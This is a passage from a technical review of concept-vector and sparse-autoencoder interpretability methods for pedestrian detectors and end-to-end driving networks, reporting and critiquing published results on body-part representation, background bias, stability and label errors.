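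Mask R-CNN clearly outperformed the classifiers. Schwalbe suggests that body parts may require larger networks. But Mask R-CNN also received larger images, 400 pixels square instead of 224, and was trained on COCO, which also supplied the body-part labels. The comparison can't separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of network size.

The 2021 paper presents its scores as curves. Schwalbe's dissertation adds numbers for Mask R-CNN and for EfficientDet-D1, a detector from 2020. These concept models used ordinary cross-entropy, a loss for individual pixels, instead of the Dice loss. The table gives the set IoU in the best layer, first with the usual confidence threshold of 0.5 and then with the threshold that worked best for each body part:

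| Body part | Mask R-CNN, threshold 0.5 | Mask R-CNN, best threshold | EfficientDet-D1, threshold 0.5 | EfficientDet-D1, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.424 | 0.436 | 0.296 | 0.340 |
| Arm | 0.254 | 0.330 | 0.242 | 0.305 |
| Leg | 0.264 | 0.326 | 0.246 | 0.310 |
| Ankle | 0.132 | 0.210 | 0.059 | 0.142 |
| Wrist | 0.119 | 0.184 | 0.069 | 0.150 |

Both detectors represent eyes, arms and legs well enough for a weighted sum to find them, although the masks are far from exact. Even the 0.330 for arms in Mask R-CNN means the predicted and labelled regions overlap in only a third of their combined area. The threshold also has a large effect on the score. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.16 more than doubled the score for ankles in EfficientDet-D1, without any change to the detector or the concept model.

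Schwalbe concludes from her experiments that small body parts tend to be best represented in earlier layers than large ones. The results for these two detectors are mixed. In both, the best layer for eyes comes before the best layer for arms. But the best layer for wrists is the same as for arms, and later than for legs.

The dissertation also examines two detectors that use the 2016 SSD design and were trained on street scenes. One was trained on KI-A, a set of computer-generated images, and the other on real images from A2D2, Audi's driving dataset. The best set IoU for legs was 0.28 in the KI-A detector and 0.20 in the A2D2 detector. For arms, the values were 0.22 and 0.18, and for wrists only 0.09 and 0.06.

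Schwalbe takes this as a sign that better detectors represent body parts better. However, the table's caption describes the A2D2 detector as about 1.5 times more accurate, while the KI-A detector has the higher concept scores in the table. Either the caption or the table has the wrong label, or the more accurate detector represents body parts less well. Two detectors are also too few to establish a general relation. Both detectors were trained on street scenes, but the concept models were trained and tested on COCO images, so the scores don't show how well the detectors represent pedestrians' legs on an actual road.

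DeepLabV3, which assigns every pixel of an image to a class, gave higher scores after training on KI-A. A late layer reached 0.42 for legs and 0.35 for eyes, compared with 0.12 and 0.10 in an early layer. This fits the earlier finding that body parts emerge in the deeper layers.

### Comparing body parts by their vectors

Once each body part has a concept vector, engineers can check whether related parts have similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

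cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| · |b|)

Here |a| is the length of vector a. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, let "leg" have the vector (2, −1, 0.5) from above, "foot" the vector (1, 0, 0.5) and "eye" the vector (0, 1, 2). The similarity is 0.88 between leg and foot and 0 between leg and eye.

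Fong and Vedaldi had already found plausible neighbours for many concepts in AlexNet. The closest vector to "dog" was "cat", with a similarity of 0.81, and the closest to "wheel" was "bicycle", with 0.86. They also added and subtracted vectors. The closest vectors to "person" minus "torso" were "foot" and "hand", which makes sense, but their similarities were only 0.12 and 0.10. "Grass" was next with 0.09, so we can learn little about body parts from this result.

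In Schwalbe's 2021 study, no two body parts had vectors with a negative similarity. Eyes differed most from the other parts, while hands were close to arms and feet were close to legs. The vectors were more distinct in the later layers, where the masks were also better. Schwalbe proposes using such comparisons to verify a network. For instance, if "arm" were closer to "eye" than to "leg", engineers would have reason to investigate.

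Overlapping labels probably produced some of this agreement. The line for an arm runs to the wrist, where the dot for the hand lies, and the line for a leg ends at the dot for the foot. Concept models trained on some of the same pixels tend to have similar vectors, whether or not the network relates hands to arms. Positive similarities are also unsurprising because every body part, unlike the background, is part of a person. A fairer test would use labels that don't overlap.

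### Does one vector work for near and distant people?

A detector could represent the legs of near and distant people with the same features or with different ones. If the features differ, a single concept model may fail at some distances, and the detector may perform better at some distances than at others. Schwalbe tested this by grouping people by relative height, apparently measured as a fraction of the image height. "Far" covered 0.2 to 0.38, "middle" 0.38 to 0.71 and "close" 0.71 to 1.33. She left out people below 0.2 and used those above 1.33 only when training on the full dataset.

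She first trained concept models on people of all sizes and tested them on each size group separately. In all three networks, she found that the differences between the groups were no larger than she expected from the lower set IoU of small objects. She judged this from the plotted scores, without calculating how large a difference to expect.

For AlexNet and VGG16, she also trained separate concept models on each group. If the networks used different features for different sizes, these specialised models should have done better on their own group. They sometimes did worse, which suggests that the networks use at least some of the same features across sizes.

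The vectors for different sizes point in similar directions. In the best layers, the vector for each size group had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the vector for all sizes, whereas two random vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. Some similarity was to be expected, because the general concept model was trained on the same people as the specialised ones. The "far" vector differed most from the general one. According to Schwalbe's dissertation, the "far" and "close" vectors were the least similar pair, but their similarity was still high.

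Schwalbe then tried to reconstruct the general vector as a weighted sum of the three specialised ones. No reconstruction exceeded a similarity of 0.95 to the general vector, which corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. Her dissertation gives two possible reasons: the three groups did not include everyone in the full dataset, and more varied examples may help a concept model capture more information.

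Another concern was that a 1×1 filter might be too small for large body parts. In an earlier traffic-sign experiment described in the dissertation, the features in a single cell of a small network were not enough to distinguish a 3 from a 5. Each cell depended on at most 18 by 18 pixels, so Schwalbe had to use a filter of 4 by 3 cells. For body parts in AlexNet and VGG16, she tried filters matched to the size of each part, for example 30 per cent of a person's height for a leg. These improved some scores but rarely changed which layer was best. She therefore kept the 1×1 filter, which also makes vectors for different body parts easy to compare because they have the same length.

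Schwalbe concluded that the representation of body parts is mostly independent of size. She repeated the experiments with specialised concept models only on the two classifiers, so the evidence is weaker for Mask R-CNN, the only detector in the study.

The result also doesn't extend to the most distant pedestrians. Schwalbe could estimate a height for only about 46 per cent of the labelled people. Most of the others either had no marked points, because they were very small or part of a crowd, or had only unconnected points, such as a single visible hand. Detectors are also most likely to miss these people.

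For the people with an estimate, the lower limit of 0.2 corresponds to 80 pixels in the images that Mask R-CNN received. With the camera assumed earlier, an adult is 80 pixels tall at about 42 metres. If the detector first halves the image's width and height, the distance falls to 21 metres, less than the 24 metres Feifel allows for braking from 30 km/h.

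## Can concepts be found without labels, and in newer networks?

With Schwalbe's concept models, an engineer can test whether a detector represents a chosen concept, such as legs, but can't discover a feature that nobody thought to label. A detector might, for example, respond to the shadow under a person, the stripes of a crossing or a shopping bag, and tests with a fixed list of body parts would miss this. Label-free methods instead search the activation maps for patterns that recur in many images, and someone names the patterns afterwards. But Lee and colleagues point out that some of the patterns may mean nothing to a person.

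### Grouping similar patches

The simplest method cuts unlabelled images into patches, runs each patch through the network and groups the patches with similar activations. Another version skips the cutting and groups the feature vectors of individual grid cells. Both methods produce groups of image regions, with each group having a centre point in latent space. Someone then has to look through each group and decide whether it shows heads, wheels or nothing in particular.

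Standard clustering puts each cell in exactly one group. This works poorly for distant pedestrians because coarse cells mix their heads with the background.

### Splitting activations into a few directions

Matrix factorisation allows such mixtures. It describes every cell as a weighted sum of a few directions in latent space, which are the same for all cells. ICE, a 2021 method by Zhang and colleagues, allows no negative numbers in the weights or the directions, so the parts can only add up and never cancel out. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, write its objective as

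minimise ‖Z − HᵀU‖², with no negative entries in H or U

Z contains the activations, with one row per cell and one column per feature. Each row of U is a direction, and H contains the weight of each direction in each cell. The expression between the bars is the difference between the activations and the weighted sums of the directions, and the method minimises the sum of its squared entries.

In an example with three features, the directions might be (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A cell with the features (4, 1, 3) is exactly twice the first direction plus the second. A cell with (0, 3, 3) is three times the second direction and none of the first. If the first direction consistently has its highest weights on heads across images, an engineer would name it "head". The method needs only images and the number of directions. For each direction, it returns a map showing where in the image that direction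 is strong.

A few directions never reproduce real activations exactly. Kůr and colleagues prove a limit on how much the resulting error can change the network's outputs. If the later layers change their output by at most L times any change in their input, the outputs calculated from the reconstructed activations differ from the original ones by at most L times the reconstruction error. Both the output difference and the reconstruction error are root mean squares over the images. For L = 3 and a reconstruction error of 0.1, the outputs differ by at most 0.3.

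This guarantee is weaker for pedestrian detection than it sounds, because L can be large in a deep network and an average over many images can hide a large error in the few that contain a distant pedestrian. The factorisation also favours whatever fills most of the images, so most of the directions may describe road, sky and buildings rather than distant pedestrians, which cover very little of a street scene.

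### Do different detectors learn the same concepts?

One remedy is to extract the directions only from image regions that show people. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues did this in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (2023) to compare YOLOv5, SSD and a detector from the R-CNN family. They used ICE to extract ten directions per layer from 300 COCO samples of people, and turned each direction into masks for another 100 samples. They then measured how similar two directions were, even across detectors, by averaging the IoU of their masks.

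A second test used named concepts. The researchers recognised legs, heads and torsos in groups of image patches that ICE had found in YOLOv5. They pasted 100 patches of each kind, one to five at a time, onto random noise and trained concept vectors in each detector on these pictures. They then measured how similar the activations for 200 COCO images were to each vector, and correlated the results between layers. The correlation is close to 1 if the same images are the most "head-like" in both layers.

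Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that the three detectors learn similar concepts and that a given concept appears at about the same relative depth in each. This could help a manufacturer that replaces its detector, because engineers would know roughly where in the new one to look for a concept such as "head".

However, all three detectors were trained on COCO, so the similarity may come from the shared training images. The comparison also used only people whose boxes covered at least 20,000 pixels. A box of that area with the CityPersons proportions is 221 pixels tall, which is how tall an adult appears 15 metres from the camera assumed earlier. The detectors may differ more in how they represent people further away.

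### Sparse autoencoders

Factorisation with ten directions gives a coarse summary of a layer that may represent hundreds of things. Networks seem to learn more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It converts the activations x of a layer into a list z, often longer than x, in which nearly all entries are zero. It then reconstructs x from that list:

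x ≈ D · z, with at most k entries of z different from zero

Each column of D is a direction in latent space. Suppose a layer has two features and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). With k = 1, it represents the activations (2.1, 2.1) as three times the third direction. If that direction stands for "person on a bicycle", the engineer sees one active entry instead of a mixture of two.

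*Position* (2025), a paper that recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active entries, so it doesn't guarantee interpretable features, and people have to find out afterwards what each entry means.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, show how much depends on the settings. They trained twelve autoencoders on GTRS, an end-to-end driving network, which turns camera images directly into a path for the vehicle. They then inserted each autoencoder into GTRS and measured how well the network still drove, using a benchmark score that covers collisions, lane keeping and progress, among other things. The table shows the results for the standard type of autoencoder:

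| Entries in z | Active entries (k) | Variance reproduced | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

The autoencoder with 128 entries reproduced the activations better than the one with 64, but GTRS drove worse with it. A small reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has kept the information the network uses to drive. The largest autoencoders gave the best driving scores, but they spread information such as the vehicle's speed over several entries, which makes the entries harder to name. Motzkus and Bernhard also warn that large autoencoders may memorise individual scenes.

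The version with 256 entries reproduced the activations best and represented speed and direction most clearly. However, it uses up to 64 entries to describe a single candidate path, which is a lot for a person to check.

### Naming features with a vision-language model

A vision-language model can do part of the naming. The usual choice is CLIP, a network that measures how well a text matches an image. CLIP-Dissect, for example, uses CLIP to calculate how well each word in a list matches each image in a collection. It then looks for the feature that is active in the images that match the word. An engineer no longer has to look through sample images for every feature, but someone still has to write the list of words. A feature with no suitable word on the list may get a misleading name or none at all.

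In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) found that the feature with the best score for a word is not always the best match, and that the best match varies between images. Their method combines many features for each word. It adds a small branch to an image classifier and trains the branch to imitate CLIP's description of each image. The engineer can then enter any word, and the method traces the branch's score for that word back to the activation maps to produce a heatmap.

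The test used a ResNet-50 classifier and Broden, the image collection from Network Dissection. For whole objects, 23.3 per cent of the heatmap's total strength fell inside the labelled region with the new method, compared with 19.7 per cent for CLIP-Dissect. For object parts, the figures were 6.7 and 6.0 per cent. Some drop is inevitable because parts are small, but the new method's lead also shrank from 3.6 percentage points to 0.7. The experiments covered only image classifiers, so they don't show whether the method could find a pedestrian's arm in a detector's activation maps.

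### From one vector per concept to one per image

Even a concept with a good name may combine several things that the network represents separately. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces*, examined this with a method that needs labels for the concept but none for its subgroups. They fitted a separate concept vector for each image:

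v = the weights for which σ(v · z), calculated for every cell z of this one image, best matches the labelled mask

A concept such as "person" then becomes a cloud of points in latent space, with one point for each image. Suppose images of nearby people give vectors around (4, 0) and images of distant people around (0, 4). The average, (2, 2), lies between the two groups and represents neither well. A vector at (9, 9) would be an outlier. The method finds outliers by adding up each vector's distances to all the others for the same concept.

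Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade tested two detectors (YOLOv5 and DETR) and four image classifiers (MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN). DETR, ViT and SWIN are transformers, networks that can directly combine information from different parts of an image. The researchers used 3,212 masks of people, vehicles and animals in 2,382 images from COCO, 2,147 masks from PASCAL VOC, another collection of everyday photographs, and 165 images of capybaras, which none of the networks had learned to recognise.

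On a sample of 950 COCO images, the average IoU between the vectors' masks and the labels was 0.55 to 0.70 in YOLOv5 and 0.66 to 0.77 in DETR, depending on the layer. These values are not comparable with the much lower ones for body parts in the previous section, because the concepts here are whole objects and the method tests each vector on the image it was fitted to. A good fit is therefore only weak evidence that the vector describes people in general.

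A better test is whether vectors for the same concept are close together. When Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade looked up the nearest neighbours of each vector, more than 20 per cent belonged to a different concept. They also grouped the COCO vectors into about 18 clusters. In the best layer of each network, 48 per cent of DETR's vectors and 43 per cent of YOLOv5's belonged to the most common concept in their cluster. On PASCAL VOC, which has simpler labels, the figures were 68 and 56 per cent.

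Some of this overlap came from the labels. For instance, "truck" included vans, pickups and semi-trailers, and some vehicles were labeled both "car" and "truck". The outliers also included faulty labels, such as a mask that contained only the outline of a capybara. An engineer can therefore use the method to check a dataset as well as a network.

Within single concepts, the vectors formed recognisable subgroups. Both detectors had separate groups for near, medium-distance and distant cars, while the classifiers had only the near and medium-distance groups. The vectors for "person" grouped by distance and by context, including pose, clothing, activity and background, with small clusters for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing. These groups partly reflect the surroundings, because each vector separates a person from the background of one image. The number of subgroups also depends partly on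 where the researchers chose to divide the clusters by hand.

The distance groups are consistent with Schwalbe's size tests, in which the vectors for near and distant people were similar but not identical. In most cases, the average vector of the best-fitting subgroup located a concept about as well as a Net2Vec vector trained on all images, or slightly better. The average vector over all images of a concept did worse.

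The method would need some changes to work on street scenes. It fits one vector for all the people in an image, so on a street with near and distant pedestrians, that vector would mix both. It also shrinks every mask to 100 by 100 cells, so the 100-pixel pedestrian in a CityPersons image would be only two cells wide and ten tall, and the head would cover about one cell.

### Transformer detectors

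Most concept methods assume that each cell of an activation map corresponds to a place in the image. This holds for convolutional networks, which are built from sliding filters, but transformers process an image as a list of vectors. In the first half of the transformer DETR, the encoder, each vector still belongs to a patch of the image, so Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade could arrange the vectors as a grid again. The second half, the decoder, uses a fixed number of vectors called "object queries", which collect information from the whole image and produce the boxes. The queries have no fixed places in the image, so the analysis had to stop before the decoder.

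In the encoder's second layer, 48 per cent of the COCO vectors matched the most common concept in their cluster, compared with only 22 per cent in the last layer. The masks fitted almost equally well in both layers, with an average IoU of 0.70 in the second and 0.66 in the last, so an engineer who checked only the masks would have missed the difference.

The starting weights also affected the fitting. In one encoder layer, it failed completely for 96.6 per cent of the images when all weights started at one, but for only 1.2 per cent when they started at zero. As with Net2Vec's low scores for body parts, the fitting procedure caused the problem rather than the network.

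DETR dates from 2020, and the tests used whole objects. They show that concept vectors can work in a transformer detector's encoder, but they don't show whether the vectors can locate a pedestrian's head or leg there.

### Networks that plan the drive

An end-to-end driving network does not have to output boxes around pedestrians, so its internal features may be the only place to look for evidence that it has detected one. Motzkus and Bernhard examined two such networks, GTRS and iPAD. They applied their autoencoders to the last features before the network scores its candidate paths. To name an entry, they looked at the scenes that activated it most, grouped entries with similar behaviour, traced entries back to the camera image and removed individual inputs.

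Several entries in GTRS responded to a car ahead, but they differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour. Other groups of entries corresponded to intersections, lane markings and straight roads. In iPAD, removing the rear camera didn't change the entries at all. This suggests that the network had learned not to use that camera, which ordinary driving scores might not reveal.

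Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, come closest to a result about pedestrians. Their network combines the image from a single front camera with the planned turn and the vehicle's recent motion in one vector, on which they trained sparse autoencoders. The camera image alone accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation in the entries, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5 per cent. The rest came from the planned turn and the recent motion.

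Gagvani and colleagues looked for entries that respond to specific objects by using an image-editing model to add pedestrians or stop signs to camera images, or to turn green lights red. They recorded which entries changed, then increased the same entries by hand and measured the effect on braking. If an entry rises when a pedestrian appears, increasing it should make the vehicle brake harder. Across the three kinds of edit, braking changed in the expected direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation between the two effects was 0.172, so one explains about 3 per cent of the variation in the other.

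Even a strong correlation would not have shown that an entry stands for "pedestrian", because an entry that causes braking and rises when a person appears might stand for any obstacle. The vector also has no spatial grid, so it can't show where in the image the network detected the person.

No published study seems to have applied label-free concept discovery to a detector trained on street pedestrians. Research on concepts that involve movement or several sensors is also rare. Lee and colleagues show why such concepts matter for driving with the example of a vehicle that has to tell a real pedestrian from a picture of a person on the side of a truck. Both may have a head, arms and legs in a single camera image.

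## When does a concept vector measure something else?

A concept vector can score well on test images and still measure something other than the concept it is named after. In street photographs, most pedestrians are on or near a pavement, so a vector trained to find pedestrians may also respond to kerbs and paving stones. If the test images come from similar streets, that response can raise the vector's score.

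Suppose a layer had only two features, one for bodies and one for pavement, and training the concept model produced the weights (2, 1) and the constant −2.5. A cell with a pedestrian on a pavement has the features (1, 1) and gets a confidence of 0.62. Empty pavement, (0, 1), gets 0.18. Both results are correct. But a pedestrian in the middle of the road, (1, 0), gets only 0.38 and is wrongly classified as background. The layer represents this pedestrian correctly, so the error is entirely in the concept model.

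### A vector that never saw its concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a vector can perform using only such side information. They used the image classifier ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden. For each kind, they trained an ordinary vector on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then collected object-free images that this vector had wrongly accepted, and trained a second vector to distinguish them from other object-free images. For "pedestrian", the wrongly accepted images would probably include empty pavements and crossings.

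The new vectors were made without any examples of their object, yet they correctly predicted whether an image contained it in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary vectors and 50 per cent for guessing. The new and ordinary vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

Some of the wrongly accepted images may have shown things that really resemble the object, such as a shop-window dummy in the case of "pedestrian", so the 74 per cent need not come from backgrounds alone. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore also replaced the background of each test image with a random one. The accuracy of the ordinary vectors fell from 83 to 55 per cent, close to guessing. (The 83 per cent comes from a separate set of repeated runs.)

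These vectors classify whole images, whereas concept models for body parts classify single cells and are trained on masks, which mark the pavement beside a pedestrian as background. Vectors trained with masks lost less accuracy on the new backgrounds, falling from 63 to 59 per cent. When they also used the same weights in every cell, their accuracy fell from 73 to 61 per cent. Masks can't remove the problem completely, because the features of a cell on someone's foot also depend on the ground around it.

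An engineer can expose this kind of error by colouring each cell of the image according to how much it adds to the score. For "building", Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that vectors often responded to the upper corners of the image, probably because sky appears there. They also found that the object itself supplied 16 per cent of the positive evidence for ordinary vectors and 23 per cent for those trained with masks. The layer's coarse grid partly explains these low values, but a "pedestrian" vector with such a result would need a closer look.

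### Which backgrounds lower the score?

Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) examined the cell-by-cell method itself in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*. They cut objects out of photographs and placed them on a photograph of another place, a patchwork of eight pieces of background, or a scene from an image generator. The objects covered 20 concepts from PASCAL VOC and 50 from ImageNetS50, a set of labelled photographs. They tested five image classifiers and two detectors, YOLOv5s and DETR.

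The Net2Vec vectors were trained on the original photographs and tested on objects pasted onto photographs of ten kinds of place. The table gives the percentage change in IoU relative to the same concept on a random mix of places. The last row uses the average of vectors fitted to single images instead of a Net2Vec vector.

| Concept | Field | Indoors | Machinery | Road | Original photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
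| Car | +10.9 | −17.8 | −27.5 | −6.8 | −6.2 |
| Bicycle | +10.9 | −10.1 | −35.0 | +0.3 | −12.3 |
| Street sign | +9.5 | −12.9 | −19.7 | −9.7 | −6.1 |
| Person | +1.1 | −1.7 | −6.9 | −2.3 | −6.3 |
| Person, averaged vectors | +3.9 | −4.3 | −10.7 | +1.9 | −14.8 |

Schwalbe and colleagues call the drop on roads alarming, and for street signs it is also surprising, since street signs belong on roads. For people, however, the evidence is weak. A fall of 2.3 per cent from an IoU of 0.45, the average for late layers, gives 0.44, and the averaged vectors did slightly better on roads than elsewhere. Both methods did worse on the original photographs than on the pasted ones, perhaps because a cut-out person has a sharper edge. The table averages over all seven networks, so results for the two detectors could differ from these averages.

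Schwalbe and colleagues trained new vectors on objects with random backgrounds, and "person" was among the concepts that improved most. This suggests that the original "person" vectors had a background problem after all. Comparing a vector's performance across new backgrounds can miss this problem, because the vector may do equally badly on all of them.

Retraining the "pedestrian" vector on images with random backgrounds also helps to find the cause of its weakness. If the new vector works equally well everywhere, the original concept images were the cause. If it still fails on roads, the detector itself may represent people less clearly there, which would matter for the vehicle's safety.

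The correction required only one new background per training image, and patchworks were not clearly better than ordinary photographs as backgrounds. On the original photographs, the retrained vectors lost little or no accuracy. Schwalbe and colleagues didn't test whether the networks themselves fail on the backgrounds where the vectors did badly. They also used whole objects, so the size of the effect for heads or legs in street scenes is unknown.

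### Choosing the counterexamples

The images without the concept influence a concept vector as much as the images with it. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, show mathematically that a vector can depend strongly on these counterexamples, which researchers often choose rather arbitrarily. If an engineer compares pedestrians in the street with empty living rooms, a vector for "street" will separate the two groups as well as one for "pedestrian".

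*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) discusses the reverse task of finding a vector for an unwanted feature, such as the pavement. It recommends taking all the training images from one class, because otherwise the vector points to a mixture of the feature and the class. For "pavement", every image would show a pedestrian and half would also show a pavement. By the same logic, a "pedestrian" vector needs images of pavements with and without people, and of people away from pavements.

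Calculating the vector differently doesn't replace such images. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that a linear classifier tends to pick up noise and unrelated features. The simplest form of an alternative, the pattern-based vector, is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. This handles noise better, but it includes everything that usually accompanies the concept. In the background test by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, pattern-based vectors reached 54 per cent, slightly less than the ordinary ones, and more training images didn't help them either. If 99 of 100 pedestrians are on a pavement, the one exception hardly changes the average.

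An engineer can also subtract the unwanted part afterwards. For vectors of length 1, the formula is

v_new = v − (u · v) u

where v is the concept vector and u the direction to remove. If "pedestrian" is (0.8, 0.6) and "pavement" is (0, 1), the result is (0.8, 0), which no longer responds to pavement. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried this for "car", using the vector trained on wrongly accepted images as u. In computer-generated images that illustrate what a vector responds to, road and vegetation became much fainter. They present the method as promising but give no scores for the corrected vectors. It also has a risk, because u may contain some features of the object itself, and the subtraction removes those too.

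### Vectors that change from run to run

Training the same concept twice can produce two different vectors. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, measure this with

stability = F1 × mean cosine similarity

F1 combines precision, the share of images accepted by the vector that really show the concept, with recall, the share of images showing the concept that the vector accepts. The mean cosine similarity measures how alike the vectors from repeated runs are. Stability is high only when both values are high. For example, the vectors from one early layer of YOLOv5 were almost identical across runs, with a similarity of 0.977, but their F1 was only 0.749, which gives a stability of 0.732.

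Mikriukov and colleagues again used patches of heads, torsos and legs on random noise, as in their comparison of three detectors. They trained on 80 of these pictures per concept, tested on 20, and repeated the training 15 times with different starting conditions. They compared three kinds of vector. The simplest has one weight per feature, like the concept models for body parts described earlier. Another has one weight per cell, regardless of the feature, and the largest has a separate weight for every feature in every cell.

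| Detector | One weight per feature, earliest layer tested | One weight per feature, best layer | Weight for every feature and cell, best layer | One weight per cell, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 0.732 | 0.915 | 0.626 | 0.399 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.509 | 0.882 | 0.647 | 0.548 |
| SSD | 0.647 | 0.909 | 0.712 | 0.567 |

The largest vectors often separated the concepts well but varied between runs, probably because they have far too many weights for 80 pictures per concept to determine. In a layer with 512 features and 20 by 15 cells, such a vector has 153,600 weights. Vectors with only one weight per cell give poor results because averaging the features discards most of the information that distinguishes a head from a leg.

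Depth matters too, but the best layer differs between detectors. For vectors with one weight per feature, the best was the sixth of ten in YOLOv5 and SSD and the ninth in Faster R-CNN. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60 pictures per concept, as 80 were usually only slightly better. Since they used the label-free method ICE only to find the patches, the study doesn't show whether vectors found without labels are more or less stable than the ones it tested.

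In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) calculated that a concept vector's variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random counterexamples, so four times as many counterexamples halve the typical deviation. Importance scores are less reliable. The common TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the concept vector raises the class score. When the step has almost no effect on an image, a tiny change in the vector can decide whether that image counts, so the TCAV score can keep varying however large N becomes. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that one run might give 0.7 and another 0.5, the score expected when the concept has no effect. Averaging the scores from several runs reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs.

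The choice of layer can also change the conclusion. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found concepts whose TCAV scores were inconsistent between layers of the same network, including for the class "sidewalk".

A concept's attribution for a single detection is how strongly a small step along the concept's vector changes the score of the box. Mikriukov and colleagues calculated this for three body parts in 712 boxes from YOLOv5, then calculated a smoothed version by averaging over 50 noisy copies of each image. With the largest vectors, smoothing reversed the sign in 8.6 per cent of cases in the fifth of ten layers, but only 2.3 per cent in the ninth. A reversed sign means that "head" appears to count against a pedestrian instead of for one.

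Mikriukov and colleagues consider the effect minimal overall and advise smoothing in early layers. That seems reasonable for statistics over thousands of boxes, but about a one in twelve chance of getting the wrong sign is high for an engineer who wants to explain one missed pedestrian.

None of these measures shows that a vector represents the intended concept. If every run uses the same street photographs, every run can learn the same mixture of pedestrian and pavement, giving vectors whose cosine similarity to each other is close to 1. The stability study couldn't detect such an error, because its pictures had random noise as background and it tested each body part only against the other two.

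### When the labels are wrong

Label errors can lower the measured score, change the vector, or both. Suppose the masks for "leg" are a few pixels too far to the left in half the images and too far to the right in the others. The errors largely cancel in training, so the vector stays nearly the same, but even a perfect concept model would get a low IoU. If all the masks have the same error, it becomes part of the learned concept.

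Masks drawn from keypoints have this kind of consistent error. For a pedestrian 100 pixels tall, Schwalbe's dot for a foot covers about 5 pixels, while a cell in a grid with 16-pixel steps covers 256. The rest of that cell may show a shoe, a trouser leg and a lot of pavement, so a "foot" vector trained on such cells could easily become partly a "ground" vector. If someone draws a line to a knee hidden behind a parked car, the mask also labels the car door as leg.

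When a background contains a second, unlabelled example of the tested object, a vector that correctly finds it gets counted as making an error. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore filtered out backgrounds that seemed to contain the object. Without the filter, the IoU was generally lower but the trends were the same. The filter was imperfect, which may explain why the IoU for "potted plant" fell by 16.5 per cent in gardens. Unlabelled people in the distance in street scenes would likewise lower the IoU for a "pedestrian" vector.

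Engineers can estimate how inaccurate the automatic masks are by drawing exact masks for a small sample and calculating the IoU between the two. If the IoU is only 0.35, a concept model that also scores 0.35 against the automatic masks may already be about as good as the labels allow. The outlier search from *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* can help find the worst labels, but an outlier may also be a correctly labelled person in an unusual place.

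### Inputs altered on purpose

Changes to an image that a person would hardly notice can alter a network's activations and therefore the result of a concept analysis. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which reviews the weaknesses of concept vectors, reports that such changes can shift importance scores substantially. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a countermeasure by Soni and colleagues (2020), who add small disturbances to the concept images during training and obtain more stable vectors.

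An attacker could also target the concept data. Schnoor and colleagues regard the dependence on counterexamples as a potential vulnerability, since choosing different ones can change the vector while the detector stays the same. In a safety assessment, the choice could skew the result without bad intent, for instance if a supplier tries several sets of counterexamples and reports the one with the best score. An independent assessor should therefore be able to repeat the analysis with other images.

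### Present in the layer, but used?

Even a vector with exactly the right meaning shows only that a layer contains information about the concept. Schwalbe and colleagues give the extreme example of a network that passes the image on unchanged. A person can still see every pedestrian in its output, but the network has recognised nothing. Restricting concept models to weighted sums guards against this case, but doesn't show what the later layers do with the information.

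Suppose a layer has two features and the second one indicates heads perfectly. A concept model with weights (0, 1) will find every head. If the next layer calculates the pedestrian score with weights (3, 0), cells with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) both score 3. The detector would then return the same boxes without any information about heads.

TCAV and similar scores are meant to test whether a network uses a concept by measuring the concept's effect on the output. But according to *ICON decomposition*, they also include the effect of anything correlated with the concept, so the test is sound only if the vector represents the concept itself. For example, if a detector's score for a person depends only on the pavement feature, with the weights (0, 1), the earlier "pedestrian" vector (0.8, 0.6) gets an attribution of 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. "Pedestrian" appears to matter, although the detector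 ignores the body and reacts only to the pavement.

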